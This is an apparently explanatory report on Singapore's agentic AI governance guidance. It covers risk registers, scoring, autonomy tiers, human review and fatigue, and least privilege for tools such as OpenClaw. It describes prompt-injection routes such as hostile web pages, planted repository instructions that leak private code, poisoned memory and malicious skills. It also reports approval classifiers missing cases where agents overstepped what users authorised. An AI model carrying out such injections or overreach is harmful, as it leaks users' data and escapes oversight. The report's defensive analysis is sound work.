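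The method starts from an agent's *capabilities*, the kinds of action it can carry out on its own, such as running code, searching the internet or making business transactions. Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to a list of tools because several search tools can give an agent the same ability, while a single tool can allow many different actions. For example, they note that an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit code.

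On its website, GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* distinguishes *baseline risks*, which apply to every agent, from *capability-specific risks*, which apply only to agents with a certain capability. In the framework's paper, the baseline risks come from an agent's components, such as its model and memory, and from the design of the system around it.

A team using the method goes through these steps:

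1. It lists the agent's capabilities and looks up the risks that the register attaches to them, along with the baseline risks.
2. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and from 1 to 5 for likelihood in its own setting.
3. It keeps the risks that reach the organisation's minimum score on both scales.
4. It adopts or adapts the controls that the register recommends for those risks.
5. It evaluates the residual risk and takes further measures if the level is unacceptable.

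Khoo and colleagues try this on two invented agents. One, *Researcher*, searches the web and writes reports. Ten of its 38 applicable risks meet the company's thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and these lead to 17 controls. Prompt injection through malicious websites, for example, scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. The suggested controls include screening inputs for attacks and using a structured search service instead of copying text from web pages.

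*Vibe Coder* builds and deploys simple web apps for people who can't program. It has more capabilities and a more cautious owner, who sets both thresholds at 3, and 25 of its 48 applicable risks remain. One of these, the deletion of database tables or files, scores only 3 for impact because the apps go to a test environment, and 4 for likelihood because a coding tool from Replit had already wiped a database. The draft register printed in the paper has only 46 risks, so the counts may come from another version.

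For the refund agent, the register would add risks that the ten factors don't name. Under business transactions, it lists payments outside approved limits and leaked payment credentials. Under official communication, it lists inaccurate promises, such as telling a customer that a refund is coming when the shop's policy forbids it. When the shop removes the agent's web browser, the list no longer includes the risks attached to internet access.

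The register also suggests controls for transactions. One is to let the agent only propose a transaction while a separate controller executes it, which resembles the shop's second design. Another is to ask the user for confirmation first. That makes sense for an agent that spends its user's money, but a customer who wants a refund will always confirm it, so the shop would need confirmation from its own staff.

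The ARC Framework adds a scale and a cut-off, and links each risk directly to possible controls. Khoo and colleagues also suggest simple forms on which developers declare an agent's capabilities, relevant risks and controls, so that a central team can check them and compare agents across the organisation. The forms probably help most in a large organisation with many agents. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has not yet been evaluated empirically.

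*Researcher*'s thresholds can remove a catastrophic but uncommon failure from the list of risks. A risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 drops out, while one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 stays in, although multiplying the scores would rank the first higher, at 15 against 12. The most basic controls, called "cardinal", are mandatory and may catch some of these cases. IMDA, by contrast, advises deployers to test for unlikely behaviour, especially if the impact would be high.

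### Missing scales and overlapping factors

IMDA gives no weights, scale or threshold for its ten factors. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that the framework classifies risk by the type of harm, unlike the EU AI Act, which uses four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Two shops could both follow the framework, assess the same refund agent honestly and reach opposite decisions.

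Khoo and colleagues offer a reason to leave the scoring to each organisation. The same failure means different things to a small manufacturer and a multinational finance company, and an invented fact that is tolerable in marketing copy would be unacceptable in legal work. A single national threshold would therefore be hard to set, but each organisation still needs its own. Without one, a project team can decide what is tolerable after it has seen the result. Writing down the threshold first takes little effort, even if the scores are rough.

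The factors also overlap. If the shop gives its agent a web browser, the agent has more outside access, more exposure to strangers' content and a wider range of actions. A deployer who adds up the scores counts one change three times. IMDA recognises some of this overlap, saying that a system can become complex through a combination of the other factors, but doesn't explain how to adjust for it.

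Adding up scores can also understate a risk. An agent that reads customer records is fairly safe if no stranger can influence it and it can't send anything out. Once it can read strangers' messages and send emails, an instruction planted in one message can make it leak the records. Khoo and colleagues call risks of this kind "combinatorial" and list them among the common residual risks. Taint tracing handles them better than scoring because it follows the route from the incoming message to the outgoing email.

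### Estimating likelihood

Likelihood is hard to estimate for an agent that can respond differently to the same request. IMDA acknowledges that agents' behaviour varies and depends on context, and it recommends running tests many times on varied data, with small changes to the inputs, in an environment close to the real one.

Even a perfect test result leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the refund agent handles 300 independent test cases without an error, the shop can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%. At 100 requests a day, that could still mean one mistake a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 clean tests. The calculation also assumes that test cases resemble real requests. An attacker who finds one message that works will send it again, so the error rate on ordinary complaints is a poor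 guide to how often attacks will succeed.

Testing can still correct a poor initial risk assessment. In the trials of computer-use agents by Google and three Singapore agencies, one agent helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of test cases, it included personal details that the application didn't need. Its recorded reasoning sometimes described the details as relevant or relied on the assumption that it had to pass on everything. An assessor who rated the task as simple form-filling might have missed this risk.

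Some failures have causes that the ten factors don't cover, such as out-of-date information. During development, Cyber Sierra's team found that its questionnaire agent gave wrong answers when the knowledge base held several versions of a document, some of them expired. The team fixed the problem by organising the documents so that the agent received only current and relevant ones.

IMDA treats testing before launch as a baseline and expects deployers to learn about the remaining risks once the agent is in use. It recommends a gradual rollout because some failures, especially those between several agents, may appear only over time and in realistic conditions. GovTech first gave its coding assistants only to its own employees, for non-critical systems and without access to MCP servers, and is now extending them to other agencies. The homeware shop could similarly start with refunds under $20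 and compare the agent's actual error rate with the shop's estimate before raising the limit.

### Triggers for reassessment

An assessment describes an agent at one moment. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the refund agent may interpret complaints differently even though its tools and instructions are the same. The likelihood estimate and the tests supporting it then apply to a system the shop no longer runs. A software-enforced limit on refunds is less affected by the change because it doesn't depend on the model.

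IMDA's answer is to repeat the assessment and to define in advance what triggers a review. It suggests four kinds of trigger:

- *Technical*: a model update or a change to a tool.
- *Environmental*: a shift in the domain or the business context, such as the shop starting to sell expensive furniture.
- *Performance*: unusual behaviour or worse results.
- *Regulatory*: new compliance requirements.

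The depth of the review depends on the change. Minor changes, such as refining a prompt, may need only a light review. Material changes, such as a new model or more autonomy, may need a full governance review. A critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment. IMDA also wants deployers to update the threat model regularly.

Treating prompt changes as minor is risky if the prompt contains an important limit. Suppose the shop's only rule against refunding used goods is a sentence in the agent's instructions. An employee who shortens the instructions could delete the rule by accident, and the change would look like routine editing. The shop would do better to base the level of review on what a change could affect.

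Someone also has to notice the change that should trigger a review. At PwC Singapore, the team that built the report-drafting agent monitors for model changes and manages the updates, so end users don't have to. A company that buys a finished agent may not know when the vendor switches models. IMDA suggests that contracts with outside providers cover security, performance guarantees and data protection. A deployer could also require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, with enough time to repeat the tests.

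## Matching autonomy to the use case

IMDA wants an agent's autonomy to depend on risk but gives no table for converting a risk assessment into a level of autonomy. The homeware shop can rate its refund agent on all ten factors and still not know whether staff should approve every refund, only the large ones or none. IMDA's closest thing to a rule is a list of points that may need human approval: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything else users want to approve themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount. For OpenClaw, it tells deployers to base autonomy on the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the task, but again gives no scale.

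The advice is also slightly circular, because the deployer has to estimate the risk before choosing a level of autonomy, but autonomy is one of the ten factors that determine the risk. The deployer could pick a provisional level, assess its risk and adjust, or could start with the impact of a mistake, which depends much less on how freely the agent makes decisions.

### The matrix from 2020

Singapore's earlier guide to AI in general had more of a method. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which the agent framework extends, contains a matrix with the severity of harm on one axis and its probability on the other. (PDPC is the Personal Data Protection Commission, Singapore's privacy regulator.) A deployer rates each as high or low and uses the result to help choose one of three approaches:

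- *Human-in-the-loop*: the AI only makes recommendations, and nothing happens until a person acts. A doctor might use AI to suggest diagnoses but make the final decision.
- *Human-over-the-loop*: a person supervises and can take over, as a driver can change a route planned by satnav.
- *Human-out-of-the-loop*: the AI decides, and nobody can override it.

PDPC considers an online shop that wants to automate its food recommendations. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer decides whether to buy, so PDPC leaves humans out of the loop. It reaches this answer without deciding whether the probability of harm is high or low. It doesn't assign an approach to the other cells of the matrix. A companion graphic in PDPC's *responsible ai made easy for organisations* (2020) places the approaches on a single scale that combines severity and probability. That scale has no clear place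 for a severe harm that rarely happens, such as an agent deleting a live database.

Companies have used the method. According to Computer Weekly, DBS Bank considered the matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and chose human-over-the-loop. Suade Labs makes software for regulatory reporting. In one product, it chose human-in-the-loop for the software's results, where a mistake could be expensive, and human-over-the-loop for tuning the model.

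The matrix rates one kind of decision, so an agent's actions need separate ratings. The dental clinic's agent can look up a slot, move an appointment or cancel an operation, and each could belong in a different cell. For agents, it also matters a great deal whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible, which it wouldn't be in high-speed trading. PDPC says in a footnote that deployers may also consider both questions.

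### Four companies' methods

The companies in IMDA's case studies match autonomy to risk in different ways.

| Company | What it sorts | What the result determines |
|---|---|---|
| Dayos | Types of IT ticket | Whether the agent acts, proposes a fix or stays out |
| MSD | Whole agents | How much review an agent gets before it goes into use |
| OCBC | Steps in one workflow | Which steps agents perform and where people check them |
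| Tencent | Types of action | Whether the agent must ask first |

Dayos built an agent to handle all its internal IT requests. Before launch, the company scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The first corresponds to severity on PDPC's matrix, and the other two correspond to factors in its footnote. Dayos avoided the circularity by leaving out probability.

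The scores produced three tiers. Tier 1 covers 60% of tickets, including password resets and status inquiries. The agent proposes a solution, and the employee who sent the ticket, rather than an engineer, confirms it or objects. Tier 2 covers 30%, including corrections to the links between business systems. The agent investigates and writes up a probable cause and a fix, but nothing happens until an engineer signs off. Tier 3 covers the remaining 10%, including security changes and updates to live systems, which the agent doesn't handle. In IMDA's terms, tier 2 gives the agent less autonomy than tier 1, while tier 3 shrinks its action space.

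**MSD** uses its five levels of agency to decide how an agent gets approved. Agents at low levels go through a light process, those in the middle need an AI impact assessment, and those at higher levels go to the company's enterprise architecture reviewers. MSD also wants software that enforces its policies while an agent runs, and wants it in place before enabling the highest levels. This method sets how much scrutiny a project needs based on the autonomy its team wants, but doesn't help the team decide how much autonomy to ask for. Dayos instead decides how much autonomy to allow based on the possible harm.

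**OCBC**'s private bank splits the work of documenting where a client's wealth came from between agents and people. Agents extract information from tax filings, company reports and property documents, then draft and check a memo. People review the assessment of the documents and approve the final memo. The agents therefore can't accept a client by mistake, but they can still mislead the person who decides. If an agent overlooks a document, that person may not notice because the memo looks complete, and checking it against the originals uses up some of the time saved.

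**Tencent** lets CodeBuddy read files freely, but by default the agent needs approval to edit them, run shell commands or make web requests. Approval to edit expires at the end of the session, while approval for shell commands lasts, even though shell commands can do more damage. The agent can also read a file of passwords without approval, although Tencent recommends stricter settings for projects that contain secrets. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), lasting "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts.

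A deployer can combine these methods. The homeware shop could let its agent look up orders freely, refund unopened items under $20 on its own, and recommend a decision on scratched lamps for staff to approve. It could leave suspected fraud entirely to people.

### The argument for graduated autonomy

All four companies give agents more freedom in some places than in others. The case for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

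1. The harm from a mistake varies greatly from one action to another.
2. People can review only a limited number of actions, and they review less carefully as the number grows.
3. Someone can tell in advance which actions could do severe or lasting harm.
4. Reviewers catch a useful share of the mistakes they see.
5. Deployers should therefore put human review where harm could be severe or lasting, and let the agent act alone elsewhere.

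IMDA makes versions of the first two points, saying that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale and warning of alert fatigue. It says less about whether sorting and review work well enough to support the conclusion.

There is good evidence that the potential for harm is concentrated in a few actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude model classify almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

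A calculation with 1,000 IT tickets shows how much this matters. The split between tiers comes from Dayos, but the other figures are invented. Suppose the agent would mishandle 2% of tickets in every tier, and a mistake costs $50 in tier 1, $1,000 in tier 2 and $20,000 in tier 3.

| Tier | Tickets | Expected mistakes | Expected loss without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 12 | $600 |
| 2 | 300 | 6 | $6,000 |
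| 3 | 100 | 2 | $40,000 |

The total loss is $46,600. If engineers review all 1,000 tickets and catch only 30% of the mistakes because they are tired, the loss falls to $32,620. If they review only tiers 2 and 3 and catch 70% of the mistakes there, it falls to $14,400.

The conclusion holds even if engineers don't tire. If they caught 70% no matter how many tickets they read, reviewing tier 1 as well would save only another $420 and take 50 hours, at five minutes a ticket.

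These figures make Dayos's decision to keep the agent out of tier 3 harder to justify. If the agent makes mistakes on 2% of tickets and a reviewer catches 70% of them, 0.6% of tickets are still wrong. Engineers doing the work themselves would have to get fewer than 0.6% wrong to do better.

### Small mistakes that add up

The $600 loss estimate for tier 1 assumes the 12 mistakes are unrelated. If the agent misapplies a rule about contractors, it may give every new contractor access to the wrong folder until someone notices. Each mistake is easy to correct, but correcting a hundred of them takes substantial work.

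Dayos has a reviewer audit a cross-section of tier 1 tickets every two weeks. A reviewer who read 30 of the 600 tickets would have about a 45% chance of seeing at least one mistake if the agent got 2% of the tickets wrong, and over 99% if it got 20% wrong. Audits like this find common faults quickly but often miss rare ones, which is acceptable as long as the rare ones do little harm.

Small actions can also add up to a large one. If staff check only refunds over $20, a fraudster may request fifty refunds of $19 instead of one of $950. Sorting refunds by size can't prevent this, so the shop also needs a limit on the total, such as its $5,000 daily cap.

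### An agent that sorts its own work

People at Dayos decided which types of ticket belong in which tier, but the agent reads each new ticket and decides whether to resolve it or send it to a human. If it classifies a dangerous ticket as routine, it acts with more autonomy than they intended for that type of ticket.

The categories overlap, so a request could be put in the wrong tier. Dayos puts access requests in tier 1 and permission modifications in tier 3, but a request for access to the payroll folder could plausibly be either. The person who sends the ticket also chooses its wording, and could make a sensitive request sound routine. The confirmation step wouldn't help, because that same person does the confirming.

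If the agent in the example above files five of the 100 tier 3 tickets as tier 1 and mishandles the usual 2% of them, the expected loss from those five is $2,000, more than three times the loss from the 600 genuine tier 1 tickets. The actual loss could be much higher, because an agent that misinterprets a ticket when sorting it will probably misinterpret it when acting on it too. If it mishandles half of the misfiled tickets, the expected loss is $50,000, more than the expected loss from all 1,000 tickets with no review.

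A deployer can reduce this risk by attaching the approval rule to the action instead of the ticket. If every change to payroll permissions needs an engineer's approval, it doesn't matter how the agent labelled the request. Tencent's method has this advantage over Dayos's, though action types can also be ambiguous.

A separate model can also do the sorting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Read-only tools and edits within the project go ahead without a check, and a second model, the classifier, judges most other actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

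In tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a code change as consent to overwrite the project's history. Dayos's tiers address how dangerous an action is, but not the separate question of whether the user authorised it.

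### Approval by habit

Reviewers may catch far fewer than 70% of mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an agent that asked for permission to act. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A newer version of the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and people caught only six that it missed.

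The testers had none of their own systems at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that automated checks are better than constant requests for approval, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that can do harm.

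If the engineers reviewing tiers 2 and 3 caught 13.6% of mistakes instead of 70%, the loss in the ticket example would be about $40,300, not much less than the $46,600 lost without any review. Dayos's ban on tier 3 work would also look more sensible. Having engineers do that work themselves would be safer if they got less than about 1.7% of it wrong.

Fatigue can come from too much work or from desensitisation to an alert that keeps coming back. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) draws this distinction in a study of alerts in medical software. An overloaded engineer needs fewer tickets, while a desensitised one needs fewer requests that look the same. A UK hospital study summarised in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that nurses with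 more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those with fewer than 10, though it can't show that the number of alerts was the cause.

Effective review also depends on what reviewers are shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. For instance, a request to run a script may show only the script's name, not which files it will delete.

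Users seem to engage more with plans than with individual actions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. People may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, so this doesn't prove that they would catch dangerous plans more often. Still, it supports IMDA's suggestion that reviewers of complex work should be able to edit the agent's plan before it starts.

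Better presentation has limits, though. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of ways to display an agent's work. With an existing display, people missed small errors that had large effects. A new design that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

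*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the most awkward result for graduated autonomy. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action individually, and some had an automated reviewer. Others set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

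The rules reduced the number of approval requests from 18 to about 11. But people with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they usually said yes. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules.

Fewer requests therefore don't automatically make people more careful. The three designs differed in several ways, and 18 requests may be too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment isn't a direct test of graduated autonomy. But it shows that the value of a middle tier in which the agent asks first depends on how well people answer. Dayos at least sends its tier 2 tickets to qualified engineers, along with a written diagnosis.

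### How much autonomy users grant

Most of the detailed evidence concerns programmers. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching for problems.

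The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was steady across model releases, which suggests that both users' habits and better models contributed.

Some human involvement appeared in 73% of the tool calls by customers' agents. Claude, which classified the calls, tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true figure is probably lower. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones. IMDA treats complexity as a reason to expect more errors, so in this respect practice goes against its advice. An obvious explanation is that approving every step becomes tedious when there are hundreds.

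Autonomy has probably increased since then. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team plans, so a model now makes most of the decisions users previously made. IMDA's four levels don't clearly cover this arrangement. They describe how much a human is involved, so an agent whose every risky action faces an automated check would be on the same level as one with no checks at all.

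Agents in other businesses may have less autonomy. A study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), found that 68% run for at most ten steps before a human intervenes.

A survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, tested whether people adjust autonomy to the task. Respondents rated how independently their agents worked on 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). About 53% gave a high rating for testing, compared with 39% for security and compliance work and 34% for planning. However, differences between activities explained only 2.1% of the variation in the ratings. Differences between developers explained 27.6%. (The rest includes individual preferences for particular activities and measurement error.)

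Developers who granted agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

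*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of software practitioners in which 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. But only 48% said they read permission requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. People may well scrutinise risky requests more than safe ones and still not scrutinise them enough.

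These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Still, if a company lets each employee choose an agent's autonomy, the setting will probably depend heavily on the employee. The company can set a maximum for each kind of work and let employees choose lower levels.

### When to raise or lower autonomy

The ticket example suggests a rough test for when human review is worthwhile. The review should cost less than the probability of a mistake multiplied by the cost of that mistake and by the share of mistakes that reviewers catch.

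Suppose a review costs $10 of an engineer's time and catches 70% of mistakes. If the agent makes mistakes on 2% of tier 2 tickets, each review prevents an average loss of $14 (0.02 × $1,000 × 0.7), which is more than it costs. If the error rate falls to 1%, each review prevents an average loss of only $7, and Dayos could let the agent act alone. By the calculation in the previous section, about 300 tickets in a row without a mistake would be good evidence that the rate is below 1%.

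Reviewing tier 3 tickets is worthwhile unless the error rate is below about one in 1,400. Showing that it is that low would take around 4,200 tier 3 tickets without a mistake. Only a tenth of tickets are in tier 3, so the company would have to process 42,000 tickets in total, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. A good record can justify more autonomy for moderately risky work, but for the most dangerous work it makes more sense to reduce the damage a mistake can do. Dayos says it will reconsider some tier 3 actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have been shown to work in real use.

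The test uses averages, so it can't settle whether a company should accept a small chance of ruin.

A record of approvals is weak evidence for raising autonomy. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, and the experiment with dangerous commands suggests that many of them would approve almost anything. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference. Better evidence would come from having engineers solve a sample of tickets before seeing the agent's proposals, then comparing their solutions with the agent's. Planting mistakes in the queue, as described earlier, would show how many the reviewers catch.

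Lowering an agent's autonomy should require much less evidence than raising it. One serious mistake, a new model or a new tool may be enough. IMDA also recommends that systems refuse an action by default when no supervisor is reachable, or when the agent tries something new that has no approval rule.

Adding approvals isn't always the best way to lower autonomy. If engineers are already approving tickets out of habit, sending them another 300 will make their reviews worse. Giving the agent a fixed procedure or removing one of its tools restricts it without taking up anyone's attention.

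Limits like these can also make it safe to grant more autonomy elsewhere. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom. Many wanted greater reliability, but more than half of the answers called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. GovTech similarly lets developers run its coding assistants in a sandbox, where the agents can execute some commands without constantly asking for approval.

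## Least privilege applied to tools and data

IMDA's limits on tools and data apply *least privilege*, the computer security rule that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes this wording from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper on protecting information on shared computers. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to refuse access by default. If an administrator forgets to add someone to a list of permissions, that person has to ask for access, but a gap in a list of prohibitions lets people in without anyone noticing.

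The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists least privilege as AC-6 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. An organisation that adopts AC-6 gives users only the access they need for their assigned work and applies the same limit to software processes that act for them, a description that fits AI agents. Optional additions include reviewing privileges regularly and logging the use of the most powerful ones.

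Least privilege reduces the damage that mistakes and attacks can do, though it doesn't prevent them. A clerk who can't open the medical records can't leak them, whether through carelessness, malice or a stolen password. With agents, the same limit also helps against prompt injection. According to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, coding agents routinely reverse the safe default of minimal access. Once installed, they have access to the user's files, credentials and network while they read text written by strangers.

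Organisations often violate least privilege even without agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. Unused access causes no visible trouble, so people have little reason to remove it. Agents make it more dangerous because they might use it when looking for another way to finish a task, whereas a clerk with needless access to the payroll database may never think of opening it.

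### IMDA's version of the rule

IMDA tells deployers to give an agent only the minimum tools and data it needs to complete its task. It adds some more specific advice:

- *Tools*: a coding assistant may not need broad web search, especially if it already has access to current software documentation.
- *Functions*: separate agents can handle separate kinds of work, such as the IT helpdesk and HR self-service.
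- *Databases*: an agent should have no write access to tables in sensitive databases unless its task strictly requires it.
- *MCP servers*: the deployer keeps a list of trusted servers and lets the agent connect only to those.

Separating functions between agents limits what an attacker gains by hijacking one of them. If the helpdesk agent can reset passwords but not read salaries, a malicious IT ticket can't make it reveal the payroll. The agents need separate permissions as well as separate roles. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that a single policy for a whole task can't give two agents working on it different authority. The protection also weakens if the helpdesk agent can request anything from the HR agent. IMDA recommends limiting the memory that agents share.

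A list of trusted MCP servers limits where an agent can connect, but one server may offer dozens of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore applies least privilege at five levels. The homeware shop, for example, can choose which tools its refund agent sees and allow each tool only at the steps that need it. It can restrict the inputs, so that a refund goes only to the original card. It can also limit the data a tool returns, perhaps to an order's price and date without the customer's address. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, that agent should receive only the access its part requires.

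One of IMDA's case studies seems to depart from least privilege. Stability Solutions, a data-integrity company, runs 26 internal agents and gives the system as much information as possible. This lets the system warn engineers when a planned upgrade clashes with a marketing campaign. But the company uses a separate, curated dataset for Howard, its first agent for outsiders.

It is unclear whether the internal system violates least privilege, because if its task is to coordinate the whole company, it may need access to nearly everything. A deployer can justify almost any access by describing the task broadly enough, so the task description needs as much scrutiny as the list of permissions.

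### A coding assistant, task by task

Suppose the homeware shop's developer uses an assistant to maintain the shop's website. The code is in a GitHub *repository*, which stores a project's files and their history. The developer could connect the assistant with a broad access token. In a similar example, Parkinson and colleagues count about 40 tools that such a token makes available in every repository the user can access, including 16 that can write.

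The developer can find a smaller set by listing each task's steps and what each step has to read, change or contact. The monthly figures here are invented.

| Task | Times a month | What the assistant needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise open bug reports | 20 | Two read-only tools on one repository | All write access, other repositories, the web |
| Fix a failing test | 20 | Read the code, edit a separate copy, run tests in a sandbox | The release system, customer data, the web |
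| Update a software library | 8 | The same, plus one download site and the library's documentation | Broad web search |
| Release a new version | 2 | Start the release process for code a person has approved | Editing the code or the release process |

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) makes the same distinction between fixing a test and changing the pipeline, the automated system that builds and releases software. An agent allowed to do one shouldn't automatically be allowed to do the other.

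Web search seems useful only for the library update, where a forum may explain an unusual error that the documentation doesn't cover. But broad search exposes the assistant to prompt injection and could leak private code. The developer could do the occasional search instead and pass on the answer. That takes more time, but a person has at least seen the text before the assistant reads it.

Running tests needs more care than the table shows, because tests are programs and an assistant that can edit and run them effectively has a shell. The limits in the table hold only if the sandbox contains no passwords or access keys and has no open network connection.

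The developer could also combine the four rows into one fixed set of permissions. The assistant could then release software during all 50 tasks, although only two require it. It could also edit code while reading bug reports from strangers.

Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack that exploited this kind of excess privilege. An instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. Limiting the agent to read access on the one repository it was working on would have prevented the attack. However, the same user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve a different repository.

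### OpenClaw

The open-source assistant OpenClaw defaults to the opposite of least privilege. It began as a hobby project and came out in November 2025. Users send it requests through apps such as WhatsApp or Slack, and it can compile research, draft emails, coordinate schedules or debug code. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw*, published on 14 May 2026, draws on the experience of GovTech, CSA and companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent.

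By default, OpenClaw inherits all the privileges of the user account that installs it. Unless the user turns on sandboxing, it can open any file the user can, including the access keys and login tokens it stores. A finance manager who installs it on a work laptop to organise meetings also gives it access to the payroll spreadsheets. Anyone who takes over the agent gains every credential it uses on the manager's behalf.

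IMDA describes several ways in which that could happen, or in which data could leak without an attack:

- *Software flaws*: by late April, a vulnerability database listed more than 400 flaws related to OpenClaw. Over 100 had a "high" severity rating and over 10 a "critical" one.
- *Shared channels*: in a Slack channel, the agent may accept instructions from any participant.
- *Add-ons*: users can download "skills", files of instructions for particular tasks. Researchers found 341 malicious skills on a public marketplace on 1 February, and the count had reached 824 by 16 February. Some skills that posed as video downloaders or similar tools installed software that steals data from Apple computers.
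- *Memory*: an attacker can plant instructions that look harmless separately. One might tell the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares a financial report, and another to copy any such collection to an outside backup. The next report then triggers a leak.
- *The model provider*: OpenClaw usually relies on another company's AI model, so it may send that company private files or emails without the user realising.

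Patches have fixed many of the flaws, but an agent with the user's full privileges would still be a serious risk in a flawless program. IMDA's advice on access would reduce that risk:

- Use several agents with narrow roles, such as one for the calendar and one for coding, instead of a single "all-powerful" agent.
- Run OpenClaw on a dedicated device or separate cloud machine, away from sensitive data. A software container on the same computer may not isolate it well enough, because containers share parts of the underlying system.
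- Allow access only to the files and applications the agent needs, and restrict what it can do within each application.
- Run it under the least privileged account that can do the job, and never as an administrator.

Two weeks later, CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) repeated much of this advice in separate lists for individuals and organisations. Only the list for organisations includes splitting the work among several agents, which is probably realistic, since few people would maintain three assistants at home.

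IMDA notes in a footnote that a user can restrict an agent's actions within an application only if the application's provider offers such settings. For example, if an email service offers only full access or none, the user can't let the agent read messages without also letting it delete them.

IMDA acknowledges that users have to trade safety against helpfulness, because a personal assistant needs autonomy and broad access to data to be useful. OpenClaw would be safe on an empty computer with no email or calendar, but it would be of little use. Splitting it into separate agents also limits what it can do. If a client emails to postpone a meeting, the calendar agent can't reschedule it unless it can read the email or another agent passes on the request. IMDA asks that broader access be "an intentional decision" rather than a default that the user overlooked. This is a sensible minimum, but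 users must still decide how much access is worth the risk.

### The same rule for consumers

On 6 November 2026, the government agencies CSA, GovTech and IMDA gave similar advice to people who use agents in their private lives. The advice, published as CSA's *Joint Advisory by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore* (2026), covers personal agents in general. In *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*, Lee (2026) reports that it followed the Singapore launch of Meta's Muse and quotes the agencies as writing that "the best protection is to limit what your agent can see or do".

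The advice has five steps:

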